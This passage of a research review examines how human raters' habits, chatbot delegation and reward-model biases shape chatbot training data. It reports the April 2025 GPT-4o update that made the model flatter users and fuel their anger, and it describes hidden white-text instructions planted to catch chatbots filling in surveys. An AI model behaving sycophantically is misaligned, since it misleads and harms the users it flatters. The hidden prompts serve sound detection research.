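In the Stanford survey, people newer to Prolific were more likely to say they had used AI for their answers. This counts against the idea that people start delegating after years of tedious paid work. Familiarity with chatbots may matter more. Veselovsky and colleagues found that people who often used ChatGPT in daily life were about 19 percentage points more likely to use a chatbot for the summaries.

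Veteran raters may also be less willing to admit using a chatbot, since they have more to lose if a platform bans them. Veselovsky and colleagues looked for near-certain signs of chatbot use, such as text from ChatGPT's web page left in a summary, and identified 31 workers, only 11 of whom admitted it.

A good record doesn't guarantee that raters will do the work themselves, either. Xu and Malkin accepted only MTurk workers with at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%, but still flagged most of them.

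### Writing an answer and choosing one

A chatbot saves a lot of work on a 100-word summary but less on a choice between two short answers, because copying the text into another window may take as long as reading it. Raters are probably more tempted to use one when the answers are long or technical. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the later published version of the Prolific study, predicts that workers will soon use chatbots for multiple-choice questions too, if they don't already. The GESIS survey combined this use with writing answers, so its 6% can't show how many people delegate choices.

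Some people who have a chatbot write their answers seem to click through the closed questions themselves. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice question about a paragraph that participants had just read. Leading chatbots answered it correctly, but only 67% of suspected chatbot users did, compared with 91% of everyone else. However, 41 of the 46 suspected users in this comparison came from MTurk, while nearly everyone else came from Prolific, so the gap may reflect a difference between the platforms. In the three Prolific studies, which avoid this problem, flagged participants also answered questionnaire scales less consistently than other people.

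If raters behave the same way, a developer who finds chatbot text in a rater's comments can't assume that a chatbot also made the rater's choices. Choices made by a chatbot could change which answer scores higher, because chatbots tend to favor certain kinds of answers, whereas random clicks would only add noise.

### A shared taste for model-written text

*AI-AI Bias* (Laurito et al., 2024) tested whether language models prefer text written by language models. Each of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films had one description by a person and one by each of five models. The same five models then chose between the human description and a model's, seeing each pair in both orders.

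In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid choices. GPT-4's product descriptions won 77% to 95% of the time when models chose, depending on the model, but only 36% of the time when people did. Across all combinations, the models picked the model-written version about 78% of the time for products, 61% for papers and 63% for films.

Suppose a developer collected comparisons like the ones about products. If raters delegated 8% of them to a chatbot, GPT-4's description would win about 40% overall, and the human's would still get the higher score. GPT-4's would score higher once raters delegated somewhere between 24% and 34%, depending on the chatbot. If only 8% of raters delegated all their comparisons, but each completed three times as many as the other raters, they would supply 21% of the data, close to the low end of that range.

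Raters who use different chatbots would not cancel out one another's biases. Żatuchin tested whether models favor their own writing beyond this general preference, and estimated an extra 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), which is hard to distinguish from zero. The order of the two descriptions mattered much more, deciding the choice for a median of 40% of items in the runs that recorded it. If a rating screen shuffles the answers, the order effect only adds noise.

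The results show that a chatbot's choices can differ sharply from people's, but they may not carry over to most training data, where a model wrote both answers. The models tested, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are now old, and the results don't show whether a chatbot would choose the long, formatted answer about the wine stain or the two plain sentences. If daily users are tired of the usual chatbot style, one who lets a chatbot do her rating could end up voting for the answers she dislikes.

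### Finding copied choices without an answer key

Most detection methods need text, and a click has no length or style to analyze. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) had an AI agent imitate real survey respondents. Existing text detectors did little better than guessing, but combining clues from all of a respondent's answers worked better. For example, the agent's answers were more uniform in length than a person's.

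Speed is also an unreliable sign of chatbot use. In the summarising study, people who admitted using a chatbot finished 22% faster than others. Xu and Malkin's suspected users took longer than others, but the difference was not significant.

Checking whether raters agree with one another can make matters worse, because two raters who copy the same chatbot will agree very often. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, correct for this by getting a chatbot's choices themselves. They sort the comparisons by what the chatbot chose, and then score each rater within each pile:

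score = rate of agreement with colleagues on the same pair − rate of agreement on different pairs

Suppose that, among the pairs for which the chatbot chose A, people tend to prefer B on 30%, and an honest rater follows the general preference 90% of the time. Two honest raters then agree on the same pair 82% of the time. One rater's choice on one pair matches the other's choice on a different pair 55% of the time, just because both choose A more often than B. The honest rater's score is the difference, 0.27.

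A rater who copies the chatbot chooses A on every pair in this pile. Her honest colleague chooses A on 66% of them, so the two agree 66% of the time whether they rate the same pair or different ones, and the copier's score is zero. A rater who clicks at random also scores zero. Only judgements that people share with each other, and not with the chatbot, raise the score.

A rater may use a different chatbot from the developer's, and even the same chatbot can give different answers on different days. The method's strongest guarantee requires that, once the developer knows its own chatbot's choice, a copied choice reveals almost nothing more about the choices of honest raters or other copiers. Zhang and colleagues tested this requirement and found that it generally fails. A weaker condition is that honest raters have more in common with each other than they do with copiers, or than copiers do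 with each other. This held when the developer and the copiers used the same model. This weaker condition is enough to catch people who copy or click at random on some or all of their comparisons, but not people who form their own view and then strategically blend it with the chatbot's.

The researchers tried the method on 10,461 comparisons that people from Prolific made between AI answers. They replaced some raters with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, chose at random or mostly gave the most common response. On average, the method scored a randomly chosen real rater higher than a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for four other methods.

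That is still too inaccurate to justify firing people. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flags 10% of honest raters would catch about 57% of cheaters. With 80 cheaters among 1,000 raters, it would flag about 46 cheaters and 92 honest people.

The method also assumes that honest raters have similar preferences, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to learn what different people want. A rater who prefers short answers on a team that mostly prefers long ones will often disagree with her colleagues, and could score below a cheater. A developer who dropped the lowest scorers might remove the few raters who choose as ordinary users would.

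### What discourages it

Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to different instructions and obstacles. The table gives the share of chatbot use that their classifier estimated:

| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Asked to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Asked not to use chatbots | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

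A direct request combined with an obstacle reduced chatbot use by more than 40%, while the vaguer request had no clear effect by itself. But people who received the direct request included fewer of the abstracts' key terms in their summaries. Chatbots can now read images, so showing the text as a picture should be less of an obstacle than it was in 2023.

Xu and Malkin also asked one group on Prolific not to use AI and to promise to comply. They flagged nobody in this group, compared with 8% without the request, but with 50 people in each group the difference was not statistically significant. On MTurk, where they disabled copying and pasting, at least 27.5% of workers still seemed to use a chatbot, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. Some people may have stopped using the chatbot without putting in any more effort themselves.

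Requests not to use AI may work better on AI agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial agents to fill in the survey. When the survey included such a request, Claude and Gemini each refused in all 30 attempts, and Perplexity completed 7 of 30. Gemini had also refused without the request. A rater could look for an agent that would fill in the survey anyway, though, and these products change quickly.

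It is harder to stop raters from using a chatbot than to stop people who write answers, because raters don't need to paste anything back. Disabling copying would stop a rater from pasting the two answers into a chatbot, but she could still send it a screenshot. Hidden instructions might catch some of these raters. Rilla and colleagues put white text on a white page telling chatbots to mention hazelnuts, and 1.6% of participants mentioned them. A developer could hide an instruction to choose the obviously worse answer, although newer models may detect such instructions.

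Developers could also make honest work easier by writing clearer instructions. Many of the people in the Stanford survey who used AI said they did so when instructions were unclear. Pay may matter too. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) is a registered trial with about 3,000 Americans on Prolific that randomly varies pay, bonuses, technical obstacles and penalties, and it is due to run until the end of 2026. Its tasks include data labelling, which is closer to rating than the writing tasks in most earlier studies.

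## Traces of rater taste in trained models

If experienced raters have unusual tastes and reward models learn them, the finished models should show signs of those tastes. Researchers have looked for them by testing reward models on other people's choices, comparing the models' opinions with those of different groups, and training models on different people's ratings. There is some evidence that the choice of raters matters, but these experiments varied the raters' sex, politics or ethnicity, not how much rating they had done.

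### Predicting the choices of unseen raters

OpenAI split its InstructGPT raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the group left out slightly less accurately than those of the groups they were trained on (69.6%, compared with 72.4%). The drop is larger than the margins of error that Ouyang and colleagues report, so the models probably learned a little that was specific to the raters in the training groups.

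However, this test can't detect a taste that all the raters share. Suppose raters in all five groups pick the long wine-stain answer 70% of the time, while ordinary users pick it 40% of the time. A reward model fitted to four groups would favor the long answer and correctly predict 70% of the choices in the fifth group, the same as in the other four. The test would show no loss of accuracy, but the model would correctly predict only 40% of users' choices.

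InstructGPT's raters were likely to have similar tastes because they had all passed the same screening, followed the same instructions, and asked OpenAI's researchers questions in the same chat room. The second group of raters skipped the screening, but comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 was an easier test. GPT-3 more often failed to follow the user's instruction at all, and people who disagree about headings can still agree that an answer should address the question. OpenAI's raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time.

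Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular set of raters, and that the instructions, the people who gave them and the fact that the raters were doing a paid job had all influenced those preferences.

### Words that chatbots overuse

Chatbots use words such as "delve" and "intricate" far more often than people do, and some observers blame the raters. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) tested this explanation in two steps.

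Juzek and Ward first looked for words that become more common when a developer trains a model on human feedback. They gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before this training and one from after, and had each version continue the text. The later version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the earlier version, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4. They consider human feedback the most plausible cause. But Meta had also given the later version other training, such as in following instructions, so the comparison can't rule out other causes.

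They then tested whether people prefer these words. They chose 30 pairs of abstracts that Llama had written from the same notes. The abstracts in each pair were almost equal in length, but one contained far more of the words than the other. They left out the most notorious words, such as "realm". The judges were 400 Prolific participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often recruit raters there. About 90% were in Africa, and their average age was 30.

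Participants chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time. This figure excludes 187 of the 400 participants, most of whom had failed attention checks, and uses only 4,039 of a possible 8,000 ratings. Juzek and Ward say that exclusions on this scale are normal in such research. But the result describes people who passed strict checks, and a developer with looser checks would also train on ratings from many of the people excluded here.

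The preference may not be real. It was statistically significant in the main test (p < 0.01), but that test treated all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though they came from 213 people judging the same 30 pairs. A second analysis accounted for this, and its figures imply a 95% interval of about 49% to 55.5% for the share of ratings showing the preference, which includes 50%. Juzek and Ward also report a very small p-value for this analysis, but it tests whether the share differs from zero, not from 50%.

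The word "nuanced" is also a problem for the theory. Its use had increased more than that of any other word, so raters should like it if their taste caused the increase. But when the abstract with more of the words contained "nuanced", participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out and put people off, as "delve" now does. The raters who trained Llama may not yet have grown tired of it, but the experiment can't show that.

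Even if the preference is real, it may not be particular to raters, because no group of ordinary users judged the same pairs. Ordinary users might also have picked the abstracts with more of these words 52% of the time. Juzek and Ward leave open whether age, region, dialect or the task itself explains the result. For instance, someone skimming an unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. This would matter most for experienced raters, who may skim many such texts, but the study did not compare participants with more and less practice.

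### Tastes that raters don't share

A reward model can also favor a trait that raters dislike. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested four reward models trained on the same public set of comparisons. They used GPT-4o to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one trait. For example, one answer might say the same thing as the other in more words. For each trait, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

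| Version with more of the trait | Chosen by reward models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| More jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| More structure, such as lists | 89.5% | About 90% |
| More agreement with the user | Slightly less often than by people | About 50% |

The reward models also favored vague answers more than people did, although the human judgments of vagueness came from the researchers themselves. Each trait had fewer than 100 usable pairs, so the human figures could be off by up to about 10 points, but the gaps for length and jargon are much larger.

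The jargon result shows how a reward model can learn a taste that its raters don't have. In a sample of 2,500 of the training comparisons, an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time. Experts use technical terms, so answers with jargon may often be better informed. A rater who picks the better-informed answer teaches the reward model to favor jargon, even if she would pick the answer without jargon when the two were otherwise equally good.

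This explains the reward models' preference for length less well. In the training sample, people's choices were related to length in much the same way as in the test pairs, where they mostly rejected the longer answer. The reward models must have picked up the preference somewhere else, possibly from the language models that their developers started with.

Three commercial chatbots acting as judges, including GPT-4o, had a different bias and chose the more agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time. If a rater lets such a chatbot choose for her, her data may therefore favor flattering answers that neither she nor other raters would have chosen.

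Except in the vagueness test, the study's participants were all Prolific workers who had passed the platform's test for AI taskers and had at least 99% of their past work approved. The study therefore provides rare evidence about what practised raters, rather than ordinary users, like. They rejected extra length two times out of three, but chose the more structured answer about nine times out of ten. On this evidence, they might like the headings in the long wine-stain answer but not its 300 words. The study had no comparison group of ordinary users, so it can't show whether either preference is unusual.

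### What the starting model contributes

A reward model starts out as a language model and can keep some of the values in the text that the language model learned from, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had ten reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built from Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about freedom and achievement, while those built from Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships.

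To check that the ratings were not the cause, the researchers trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same 77,000 comparisons with the same settings. The gap between the models narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Someone who saw only the finished models might wrongly guess that one had learned from more individualistic raters.

More ratings can reduce the difference. With another collection of ratings, the gap between Llama and Gemma largely disappeared after about 100,000 comparisons, but reward models built from a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly even after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, so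 inherited values may be weaker in large commercial projects, but the researchers didn't test that many. They also measured single words, and the starting model may have more or less influence on the layout of a long answer.

### Whose opinions reward models match

Another approach is to have a reward model score every possible answer to survey questions and see whose answers the scores match most closely. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) did this with seven open reward models and 493 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. Elle converted each model's scores into percentages, treated these as the share of a population choosing each answer, and compared them with the real answers of 60 social groups.

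The models agreed most with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Their rankings of the groups were similar, with an average correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical rankings), but were less consistent for education (0.42). Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group made little difference.

This doesn't mean that Southerners rated the training data, because the study compares the models with the public, not with their own raters. A weak model could also produce the same pattern by accident. If a reward model can't distinguish between the answers, it gives them similar scores, which look like evenly divided opinions. It will then seem to agree with whichever groups are most divided. In another of Elle's tests, three of the seven models showed no clear preference between sensible sentences and absurd ones, such as "My dog wants a walk" as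 a comment on a man from the Middle East. Elle gathered most of the data between July and September 2024, so the results describe an older generation of models.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, instead used choices between chatbot answers, which are closer to what reward models are built to judge. They measured how often nine reward models agreed with PRISM participants about which of two answers was better. Agreement varied most by religion, ethnicity and location. For one model, RM-Mistral-7B, agreement differed by 8.1 percentage points between the best-matched and worst-matched regions, but by only 1.9 points between genders.

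Li and colleagues suggest that the regional differences may arise because companies hire many of their raters in a few places with low wages and good English. They didn't test this and had no records of who rated the training data. They compared RM-Mistral-7B with a second reward model built from the same starting model but trained on different preference data. The second model's regional gap was 5.1 points. The preference data therefore seem to matter, but two datasets can differ in their questions and answers as well as their raters.

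Neither study grouped people by how much they used chatbots. PRISM records this, so Li and colleagues' method could show whether current reward models agree more with daily users than with people who rarely use a chatbot. A clear difference would not prove that heavy users had supplied the ratings, because their choices may be more consistent and so easier to predict.

### Training the same model on different people

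The most direct test is to change only the raters. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, came close to this with 1,095 Prolific participants in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender on qualities including toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers then trained separate copies of seven language models on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings from each group.

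Differences between groups of raters can affect what a trained model writes. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' improved models' emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points. Using White instead of Black participants' ratings improved it by 4.7 points, and using women's instead of men's ratings improved results on toxicity by 3.4 points.

Differences between the groups of raters may not explain all of these gaps. Only about three people rated each answer, so a model trained on women's ratings learned from a partly different set of answers than one trained on men's. People within each group also disagreed a lot. Their agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

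How the researchers collected and combined the ratings mattered even more than which group they chose. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority verdicts, and a five-point scale worked about 22% better than a yes-or-no question. If two companies hired the same raters but processed the ratings differently, their chatbots could differ more than if they had hired different raters.

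The same design would work for studying rater experience. A developer could train one copy of a model on ratings from new recruits and another on ratings from veterans, with both groups judging the same answers under the same guidelines. The developer could also train two copies on random halves of the recruits' ratings to measure how large a gap chance alone would produce.

### Feedback buttons and the GPT-4o update

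In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic, partly because of ratings from users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update three days after the release.

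The update added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favor agreeable answers, and that this probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

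The buttons were probably only part of the cause. The same update changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the button data.

OpenAI did not say how many people supplied the feedback, how often each did so, or whether it limited any one person's influence. Without a limit, heavy users would have more influence. People may also be more likely to press a feedback button when they are delighted or annoyed. The case shows that feedback from self-selected users can contribute to an unwanted trait, but not that heavy users like flattery more than other people do.

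Before releasing a new model, OpenAI tried it with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers, whom OpenAI describes as experienced model designers, said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision. In this case, the experienced judges noticed a fault that the users' ratings had not revealed, so a reward model that matches users' immediate reactions is not always better.

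Users may also judge flattery differently from paid raters because the flattery is aimed at them. The experienced raters in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose the more agreeable answer only about half the time, but they were reading replies to someone else's opinion. They might have chosen it more often if the chatbot had been praising their own opinions.

### Four sources for the same trait

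If a finished chatbot gives the 300-word answer about the wine stain, with headings and bullet points, the answer alone doesn't show where that style came from. The language model may have learned it from web pages before anyone rated its answers. Raters may have been following guidelines to reward thorough answers, or they may have liked long answers themselves. Training may also have made a slight preference for length much stronger.

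Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove in *BA-DPO* that ratings can't fully separate an answer's true score from the raters' biases. They extend the Bradley-Terry model by giving each rater a personal bias towards a trait such as formatting. The model predicts a rater's choices by adding her bias to the true score of every formatted answer. Adding a point to the true score of every formatted answer and subtracting a point from every rater's bias therefore leaves all the predicted choices the same.

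For example, suppose a new rater picks the formatted answer A over the plain answer B 60% of the time, and a veteran picks it 75% of the time. At least three explanations fit these choices equally well:

| | True advantage of A | New rater's bias | Veteran's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are equally good | 0 | +0.41 | +1.10 |
| The new rater is unbiased | +0.41 | 0 | +0.69 |
| The veteran is unbiased | +1.10 | −0.69 | 0 |

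More ratings from the same two people would not show which explanation is right. But in every row, the veteran's bias is 0.69 points higher than the new rater's. Ferrara and colleagues prove that ratings determine such differences if shared comparisons link the raters, directly or through other raters, and the answers in those comparisons differ in the trait.

Ferrara and colleagues tried the method on MultiPref, a dataset that records which of its 227 raters made each choice. Ordinary training on these choices made a model's answers longer. The new method removed about half of the increase by treating the raters' shared preference for length as a bias and keeping answers close to their original length. If longer answers were more useful, the method would have removed something people wanted. They say that whether the preference is a bias can't be determined from the data, and that developers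 have to choose how to treat it.

A developer that recorded its raters' experience could use this method to estimate how much more veterans favor formatting than new recruits do. It could also have ordinary users judge some of the same pairs and treat them as a third group. This would show how much each rater group's preferences differ from the users', but not whose taste is better.

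## Which raters should count and how rating could be redesigned

Whether a developer should rely on veteran raters or ordinary users depends on what it wants the ratings for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. An experienced rater can be valuable in one role and a problem in another.

### One rater in three roles

Raters who extend the designers' judgement try to choose as the designers would if they had time to read every answer. If the designers think a rater chose wrongly, they can overrule her. Raters who supply evidence tell the designers something they don't know, either a fact or what a population believes or likes. Raters with authority settle a question because of who they are, as a legislature does, and the designers agree to accept the result even if they dislike it. Coyne thinks raters could have this authority only as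 a random or representative group.

Each role calls for different people, questions and checks:

| Role | Whom to hire | A suitable question | How to check the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who choose as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own choices |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether raters agree |
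| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or good judges of public taste | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't require agreement, because people differ |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to write this? | Don't require agreement, because people differ |

How much an experienced rater should count depends on what the developer wants from the ratings. Suppose a rater who has made ten thousand comparisons picks the long, formatted answer about the wine stain. If the designers want thorough answers and she has learned this from them, her experience is what the developer is paying for. If the developer wants to know whether the advice would make the stain permanent, her experience helps only if it has taught her something about laundry. If it wants to know which answer users prefer, her experience may have made her choice less typical.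 And if the developer has asked the public to decide how its chatbot should behave, her ten thousand comparisons give her more say than members of the public who made fewer.

Developers can undermine their plans by mixing these roles. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, because OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. He classes Anthropic's 2022 project as evidence, because its researchers let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. But the researchers' Slack discussions with the workers made the workers' judgements less independent.

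Coyne assigns matters of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, mainly to extension. No fact settles them, and he thinks companies have a right to decide how their products talk. That is reasonable when a company says only that it likes its chatbot's style, but raters hired for agreeing with its staff can't support a claim that users like it.

### The case for experienced raters

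Experienced people sometimes notice things that others miss. Frequent chatbot users did in the study by Russell and colleagues, and so did some of OpenAI's expert testers before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI says these testers had absorbed its Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave, so they were applying the company's judgement. The users who tried the update may have been right about what they liked, but their approval couldn't show that the model behaved as OpenAI intended.

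Experts may also be less impressed by polished prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 graduates of creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated people from Prolific to compare short literary passages by human writers and by chatbots, all imitating famous authors. When the chatbots had only instructions and examples to work from, the published odds ratios imply that the creative writing graduates judged the AI passage better written about 27% of the time, compared with 57% for the Prolific readers.

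After the researchers fine-tuned a chatbot on each author's complete works, which removed many of its clichés, trained readers picked the AI passage 58% of the time and general readers 70%, so the trained readers weren't simply hostile to AI. Before the fine-tuning, they agreed with one another far more than the general readers did (0.41 against 0.08, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). That suggests a shared standard, but people taught in the same classrooms can share a standard that differs from what the public wants.

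Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report the same split between 28 expert and 131 lay judges. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies with a similar pattern, where average readers placed AI above human writers and literary experts placed it below. But those studies also differed in the human writing they used. The experts compared AI with professional writers, while in one of the studies of average readers the human texts came from average writers. All of these findings concern knowledge of literature, which a person doesn't acquire just by rating thousands of chatbot answers.

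There is less support for the idea that developers need veterans to get consistent comparisons. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters identified the better of two outputs more reliably by comparing them directly than by scoring each against a list of criteria. This held for raters with different amounts of experience. But the better outputs also tended to be longer, so a rater who simply preferred longer outputs would have done well. About two thirds of the direct comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length.

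### The case for ordinary users

Ordinary users have to use the product, and if they like plain answers, a rater who says they prefer headings is wrong, however expert that rater is.

Patients also know when an answer confuses or reassures them. In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, patients scored ChatGPT's answers 0.70 points higher than text from institutional websites on a seven-point scale, averaged across satisfaction, comprehensibility, trust and reassurance. A radiologist could check the facts in both texts but would be a poor judge of which one a nervous patient could follow.

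However, users' first reactions may not last. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tracked people's reactions to chatbots that tried to build a relationship with them. People enjoyed this at first but enjoyed it less over repeated conversations, while their ratings of the chatbots' helpfulness stayed stable. A developer that trains on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much users will like this behaviour later.

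This favors experienced users, though not necessarily experienced raters. Someone who has used chatbots for a year may predict a new user's eventual taste better than the new user can. But exposure can also increase people's liking for AI. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for this in future. So a developer can't assume that experience makes people harder to please, and would have to ask the same users again after several weeks to find out.

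### A dose, a joke and an election

When a chatbot tells someone how much of a painkiller she can safely take, whether the dose is right is a question of fact, so the developer needs raters who know about medicines. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 300 non-experts evaluate medical answers from doctors and a language model. On average, they rated the model's inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. The inaccurate answers were no longer than the doctors', so length doesn't explain this. The model is now old, and participants in *But it sounded confident* did better. They generally recognised accurate advice and often, but not always, spotted inaccurate advice.

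Experience as a rater doesn't make someone an expert in medicines, and even people with medical knowledge disagree about errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators at beginner, advanced and expert level each checked 70 chatbot answers about medicines. Beginners reported factual errors in 46% of the answers, advanced evaluators in 33% and experts in 56%, so the errors they noticed didn't rise steadily with expertise. A doctor's general approval can't replace checking either. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians' satisfaction with answers was unrelated to the accuracy of the literature the answers cited.

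Some medical questions also depend on values or clinical philosophy. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers about mental health. The reliability scores for their ratings were between 0.09 and 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews revealed three approaches: putting safety first, putting the person's engagement first, and giving more weight to culture. Training a chatbot on the average of their ratings would produce one that follows none of these approaches. Three people can't show how common such disagreement is, but hiring more psychiatrists wouldn't remove it if they want different things.

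For jokes, a developer mostly wants to know how the audience reacts. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested five experts on pairs of captions from the *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest, in which the public votes on thousands of captions. The experts chose the funnier caption in each pair.

| | Matched the crowd: 1st against 1,000th place | Matched the crowd: 30th against 300th place |
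|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 78% | 61.6% |
| Majority vote of the five experts | 84% | 66% |

GPT-4o fine-tuned on the crowd's rankings agreed with the crowd on 82.4% of similar easy pairs and 63.2% of similar hard ones, about as often as the experts did. Experts are therefore fairly good judges of what an audience finds funny, but a developer that can ask the audience hardly needs them. The voters chose to rate *New Yorker* captions, so they are a particular audience, and a chatbot that learned from them might not amuse anyone else.

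Experts may still be right to prefer a joke that most people dislike. A developer that wants its chatbot to have a distinctive sense of humour could hire comedians as raters for that reason, as long as it didn't present their preferences as those of users.

Coyne's example of a political question is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or decline to answer. The winner is a matter of fact, but whether to decline depends on how a widely used product should treat a public controversy, and Coyne thinks a representative group should decide that. An experienced rater could apply the group's rule consistently, but her experience gives her no special right to write it.

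Choosing the group is hard. A representative sample of Americans has no obvious right to decide for users in India, and a group that rates political answers for months may come to think differently from the people it represents. A developer could appoint a new group for each major decision, but would have to brief each one. The developer would also have to accept rules it disliked, because if it kept a veto, the group would only be giving advice.

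### Changes to rating programmes

The easiest change is to record each rater's history, including how many comparisons they have made, under which guidelines, and how often they use chatbots. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, datasets available to researchers don't always identify raters, and they usually lack records of what raters had seen before, how long they had worked, and when they took breaks. Developers need these records to reweight comparisons by rater experience.

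A short questionnaire about attitudes to AI would also help. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked AI-generated labels missed more errors if they had a favorable view of AI, while people with a more negative view changed more labels that were already right. The main drawback of collecting this information is that it reduces raters' privacy. Raters may also understate their chatbot use if they think the developer will suspect them of letting a chatbot do the work.

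A developer could also record how raters read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking and found that raters often didn't finish reading the answer they rejected. Similar tracking could show whether experienced raters judge long answers by their opening lines. But constant tracking might make raters feel watched and read differently, so a developer might use it only on occasional test sets.

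Reserving a steady share of the work for newcomers would limit the effects of long practice. If people counted as newcomers for their first 500 comparisons, a developer would need about 65 new people to supply a fifth of a dataset as large as Anthropic's 162,000 comparisons. The developer would have to train them and accept more beginners' mistakes. Newcomers to a project may also be practised at other paid tasks, and hiring them wouldn't remove selection effects.

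Capping how many comparisons each rater makes would stop a few people from dominating. With a limit of 500 each, the same dataset would need at least 324 raters. Recruitment and training would cost more, and the developer would lose some of its best raters' work. The developer could assign those raters to fact-checking, which doesn't require them to have typical taste.

Even a strict cap won't help much if the raters resemble one another because they work for the same firm. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* uses a standard formula from survey statistics to show how much information is lost:

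effective number of raters = number of raters / (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within groups)

If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and ratings within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among chatbot raters, so the figure is only an illustration. But because raters at the same firm may judge alike, there is reason to limit how much data comes from any one firm as well as any one person.

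Developers could also give raters some of the same pairs twice. Repeats a few days apart would show how steady a rater is, and repeats months apart could reveal a lasting change in taste. If one comparison in 20 is a repeat, the developer gives up 5% of its fresh data. Ghafouri and colleagues think that even a small set of repeats would be useful, though they don't know how small it could be. Repeats can't reveal differences in interpretation, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" could both look steady.

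If raters judged correctness and taste separately, a good layout couldn't make up for a wrong dose. Coyne recommends separate systems for different qualities, but leaves open how much each should count. One solution is to have specialists remove the incorrect answers and then let users choose among the rest, though specialists are expensive and the extra step slows the process. More detailed questions don't guarantee better judgements. Raters in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 4.7 minutes to apply a list of criteria and 1.9 minutes to make a comparison, yet the comparisons were more reliable.

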